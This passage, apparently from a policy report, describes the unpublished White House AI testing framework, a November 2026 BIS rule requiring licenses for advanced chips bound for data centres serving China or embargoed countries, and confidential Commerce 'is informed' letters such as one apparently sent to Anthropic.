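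The White House finished the testing framework on August 3 but did not publish it. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reports that it also withheld the testing metrics and the date when companies would start using them. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found no change by September 10. The framework was still secret on October 13, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the result a de facto licensing system. Outsiders didn't know, among other things, which models it covers or whether a developer that takes part can still share its models with other governments.

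Kessler had also expected more rules on frontier releases. The main new export rule, which took effect on November 19, concerns chips instead. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a company now needs a license to export advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data center that provides large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS wanted to stop those companies from renting access abroad to chips they can't buy.

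This is a more conventional way to limit remote access. The license requirement applies to the chips, which are physical goods, so BIS doesn't have to claim that using a computer over the internet is itself an export. The same rule formally removed the Biden-era control category for AI model weights, so export law now contains less about AI models than it did in June, when Lutnick restricted two of them.

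The rule doesn't settle whether Commerce could send another letter like the one Anthropic received. "Is informed" letters are confidential, and the public learned about the first one mainly because Anthropic had to explain why its models had gone offline. A developer that got a similar letter before a launch could postpone the release without explaining why.
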